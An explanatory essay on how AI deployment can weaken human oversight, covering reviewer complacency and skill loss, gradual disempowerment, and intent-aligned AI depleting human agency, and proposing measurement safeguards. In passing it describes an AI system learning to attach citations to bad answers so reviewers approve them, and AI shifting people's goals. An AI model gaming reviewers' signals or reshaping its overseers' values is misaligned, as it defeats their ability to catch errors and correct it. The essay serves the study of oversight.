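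"Model" means much less here than in ordinary speech. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees counts as a model of the room. The theorem therefore does not prove that overseers must understand an AI system's inner workings, but it helps to explain why they fail when a sign they rely on stops tracking the system's state. For example, a reviewer might do well by approving every answer with citations, until the system learns to add citations to bad answers too. The rule h can also change, for example when the system's good record makes the reviewer less attentive.

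### How an AI system can weaken each part

A company can lose sight of its goals if it lets an AI system propose them. Chin and colleagues warn that AI tools for management consulting tend to favour aims that are easy to measure over a short period, such as revenue growth or lower costs. The company may then drift from what it cares about even though no single decision looks wrong. A company that has paid heavily for a system built around one goal can also end up keeping that goal because changing it would cost too much. Chin and colleagues would let AI help set everyday goals, which people can check quickly, but only advise on strategy, where a mistake may take years to show.

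Overseers have more trouble detecting failures when they rely on a figure that hides them. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and settled routine queries in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for staff. Klarna hired fewer people as a result. But service got much worse in unusual cases, which barely affect an average over millions of easy ones. The company later resumed hiring.

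People can also make decisions without using the information in front of them. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, in which soldiers killed pro-democracy protesters. Many Koreans thought the slogan, which an AI tool had allegedly suggested, mocked the democracy movement. As Chin and colleagues recount, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed off without opening the attachments, and none raised the history of the date. The slogan was reportedly added later, without approval. The seven approvers gave little protection, but we can't say that the AI made them careless, since people also sign things unread when no AI is involved.

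An overseer who spots a problem must still be able to step in. Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues, in which people worked on fractions or reading questions with an AI assistant until the researchers took it away without warning. In the fractions task, they then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who never had the assistant. They also gave up more often. A reviewer who has to take over from a failed system would be in a similar position, although part of the difference in scores may come from the surprise of losing the assistant rather than from lost skill.

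Trivedi and colleagues imagine how such failures could combine in radiology. Junior doctors learn to read scans that an AI has already marked, senior doctors lose practice, and the AI learns from the readings that doctors confirm. The doctors come to miss the same things as the AI. This can ruin oversight even if the doctors are as accurate as before. If the AI misses 10% of tumours and a doctor working alone misses 20%, only 2% escape both when their mistakes are unrelated. But if the doctor's misses include every tumour that the AI misses, 10% escape both, and the doctor has corrected none of the AI's misses.

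### Why rising approval is ambiguous

Suppose that reviewers approve more of an assistant's answers than they did a year ago. The assistant may have improved, or the reviewers may have relaxed. If they never reject correct work,

share approved = 1 − error rate × catch rate

and a change in either rate can produce the same rise in approval:

| | Errors per 1,000 answers | Catch rate | Answers approved | Errors that slip through |
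|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 100 | 80% | 920 | 20 |
| Now, if the assistant improved | 50 | 80% | 960 | 10 |
| Now, if the reviewers relaxed | 100 | 40% | 960 | 60 |

The company can't tell from the approvals whether reviewers are missing 10 errors or 60, so it needs another measurement. It could add answers with known faults to the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. This works if the planted faults resemble the real faults and somebody knows the right answers.

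Often there is no known correct answer to compare raters' judgments with, for instance when they judge whether a reply is tactful. Raters can then mark old replies again to check whether their judgments have changed. Suppose they approved 70% of replies last year and approve 82% of this year's. If they now approve 78% of last year's replies, then 8 of the 12 points come from a change in the raters and only 4 from better replies. Raters who remember the old replies may repeat their old marks, which would hide some of the change. The 8 points could reflect lower standards, or the raters may have learned that some replies they used to reject were good.

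### Gradual disempowerment

Voters, customers and workers oversee institutions in much the same way as a reviewer oversees an assistant. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken this oversight little by little until people could no longer recover it, without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work and thought.
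- AI that did most work better and more cheaply would weaken both influences. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits, for example, would have less reason to listen to its citizens.
- Competition makes it hard to hold back, since a firm that insists on strict human oversight may lose to one that doesn't.
- Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

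People might stay well off for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but lose their say in a booming economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

Feedback between AI and the people who direct it is reflexive when AI shapes what voters and officials want, and they then decide how much more to hand over to it. A worker can lose bargaining power to a machine without changing their mind, so that loss alone is not reflexive feedback.

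People who lost their wages and lived on investments or public payments would rely even more on the state to protect their property and share out money, just when the state needed them less. This would be true even if AI advisers warned them of trouble. Many people also own very little, so a few people could end up with enormous power, which is a different danger from humans in general losing power.

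*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI need not be bad. Aligned AI, which has the aims people want it to have, could be less selfish and more competent than humans, and so give people more effective control. The essay also asks why people couldn't respond to the problems as they emerged. It guesses that these problems are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

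Responding to problems as they emerge works only while people can still notice them and act. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would keep that ability, because each loss of influence makes the next one harder to resist. Good advice may not be enough either. Governments have had clear scientific advice about climate change for decades and still struggle to act together. Much of the dispute is about whether AI advisers would make it easier or harder for governments to cooperate, which nobody knows.

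There is little direct evidence for the argument so far. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that workers' share of US output has stayed near 60% for over a century, through earlier waves of automation. A lasting fall in that share would be an early sign that they are right. They say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

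### Preserving agency as well as following intent

An AI system could follow people's wishes faithfully and still leave them less able to run their own lives. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that systems built to satisfy human intentions will tend to do this, because changing what people want is often the easiest way to satisfy them. People may not resist, since they can feel in control when they are not. The paper proposes that AI systems aim to preserve human agency, people's capacity to control their present and future goals, as a separate objective alongside usefulness.

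In a hypothetical case, an assistant can either write a manager's reports or coach the manager to write them. Writing the reports scores 10 for usefulness but leaves the manager able to do only 2 of their 6 main tasks unaided. Coaching scores 7 and leaves the manager able to do all 6. An assistant that counts only usefulness will write the reports. If each task the manager can still do unaided adds 1 point, coaching scores higher, 13 to 12.

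Mitelut and colleagues also simulated simple learning agents that took recommendations from a truthful AI that never coerced them. When the AI could affect the agents' values, it changed their goals drastically, even though its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than the other influences on them. Mitelut and colleagues suggest hard-coded limits on such influence, an idea close to bounded influence. The simulation shows that weak influences can add up, but not how quickly real people would change.

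Somebody would also have to decide what counts as agency and how many points it is worth. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems must increasingly make these evaluations, because people cannot foresee the effects of very capable systems. Overseers would then depend on the system's own estimate of whether they were still in charge, so they would need an independent check, such as a regular test of what they can do without the system.

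### Comparison groups and withheld advice

To learn whether an AI is changing its overseers, a company can keep some comparable people away from it. It could assign reviewers at random to work with the AI or without it, and later test both groups on answers with known faults. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 75%, it would need about 1,100 known faults per group. A fall to 50% would need only about 36. (These figures allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and treat all checks as independent, which is optimistic because one reviewer's checks tend to resemble each other.)

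The comparison group must stay unexposed, but its members may use AI at home or pick up new habits from colleagues. METR also found that many programmers would no longer agree to work without AI. The company loses the help the AI would have given the group. It must also set up the group before deployment, because afterwards there may be nobody left who hasn't used the system.

A method that takes fewer resources is to withhold the AI's advice in a random sample of cases, so that the reviewer judges those without it. If the advice prevents 10 errors per 1,000 decisions, withholding it from 5% of cases leads to about one extra error per 2,000 decisions. Even that may be hard to justify in medicine. Chin and colleagues propose a related safeguard for content recommendation, in which outside checkers examine a random sample of an AI's actions to see whether it is shifting people's views.

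Withholding advice measures its immediate effect on a decision, but can miss the effect of months of earlier advice on the reviewer. The reviewer may have absorbed the AI's bias, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did. A comparison group would reveal this change. Moving reviewers between several AI systems, an approach modeled on context swapping, would not prevent it if all the systems biased people in the same direction.

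### Regular practice without AI

Regularly working without AI can maintain a skill and show whether it is fading. If AI doubles a reviewer's output, working without it one day in ten reduces total output by only 5%, from 20 units to 19. That is worthwhile if one day in ten is enough practice, but for most jobs nobody knows how much is enough. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days throughout, and their detection rate still seems to have fallen.

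How people use AI on the other nine days may matter as much. Chin and colleagues cite a study of management consultants by Randazzo and colleagues. Consultants who questioned and extended the AI's output at every stage became better at using AI, and those who gave it selected subtasks improved in their own field. Consultants who handed over whole problems improved at neither.

People can safely lose some skills, such as lighting a fire by rubbing sticks together, because they have matches. But overseers need the skills that reveal an AI's mistakes, and using AI to help with checking can erode these too. In work by Rani and colleagues, also cited by Chin and colleagues, people who had long used AI tools to spot misinformation spotted less of it once they lost the tools.

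### Slower and reversible deployment

Developers can change a model within days, whereas people take weeks to years to develop new skills, routines and laws. One way to narrow this gap is to deploy AI in small steps. Chin and colleagues suggest that organisations treat an AI system like an employee and promote it gradually. They also recommend demoting it to its previous job if it does a new one worse than the people it replaced, and always having a plan for managing without it.

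This works if the harm appears before the next promotion and demotion undoes it. When people change slowly, a month-long trial may show only a fraction of the eventual effect. Some effects also outlast their cause. In a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues with about 5,000 users of the social network X, switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the change persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. Reviewers may likewise not return to their old standards after their company removes an AI system.

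Slow deployment delays the benefits of AI as well as the harms. A company that slows down alone may also lose customers to one that doesn't, so the limit may have to apply to all competitors. But Trivedi and colleagues point out that waiting for proof of harm is also risky. By the time a technology's consequences are undeniable, people may depend on it so much that changing it is very expensive, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

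### Tests in which people adapt

It would be better to find these effects before release. Trivedi and colleagues propose *dynamic evaluation*, in which the people or programs in a test change how they act in response to the AI. An ordinary test scores a policy π on a fixed distribution of situations D. In a dynamic test, the distribution depends on the policy:

static score = μ(π; D)

dynamic score = μ(π; D_π)

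where μ is the scoring rule.

An assistant that makes fewer errors can still be the less safe choice if reviewers check its work less carefully. Suppose assistant A makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks and assistant B makes 50. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors from each, they miss 20 of A's and 10 of B's, so B looks safer. But if they relax with B because it is more reliable, and catch only half of its errors, they miss 25 and A is the safer choice.

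Trivedi and colleagues set demanding conditions for a valid test. The other parties must adapt strategically rather than at random. Because each party may try to predict the others' predictions, the testers must decide how many layers of prediction to include. They must also state what kind of equilibrium they expect the parties to reach, and make scores comparable across runs and systems. Trivedi and colleagues say that no existing method meets all these conditions.

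Even a test that met these conditions would depend on its assumptions about people. If the simulated reviewers' catch rate for B's errors fell only to 70%, they would miss 15, and B would still look safer than A. Developers therefore need experiments on real reviewers before they can trust the simulated ones. They could use real people in the test instead, but the test would then last as long as those people take to change.

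### Recording standards without freezing them

Reviewers can write down their standards before they start using an AI system, and mark a set of examples to go with them. Chin and colleagues recommend something similar for individuals, who would note their goals before using AI heavily and review them from time to time without its help. Keeping such a record takes little effort and makes later changes visible. But it assumes that people can express what they care about in advance, and they may not think of everything. For example, probably nobody at Starbucks Korea had written a rule about tanks and the 18th of May.

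A record becomes dangerous if the company treats it as a permanent rule. Control includes the ability to change goals, and Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who misses a flight by refusing to leave a blocked road. Fixed standards can also lock in old mistakes, as initial reward does. For example, a mathematician might once have resolved to accept only proofs that a human had followed line by line. Computer-checked proofs are a good reason to drop that rule, and a company that still enforced it would wrongly treat the mathematician's learning as a decline.

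Sometimes an independent outcome can show which of the two has happened. If doctors accept more of an AI's readings and fewer patients turn out to have missed tumours, the new standard is probably better. For qualities such as tact or political balance, there may be no such outcome. The reviewers could then explain their reasons for each change in their standards to people who have not used the system, and ask whether they agree. Those people may reject a good reason because they lack the experience behind it, so if they disagree, the company should look more closely at the change before deciding whether to restore the old standard.
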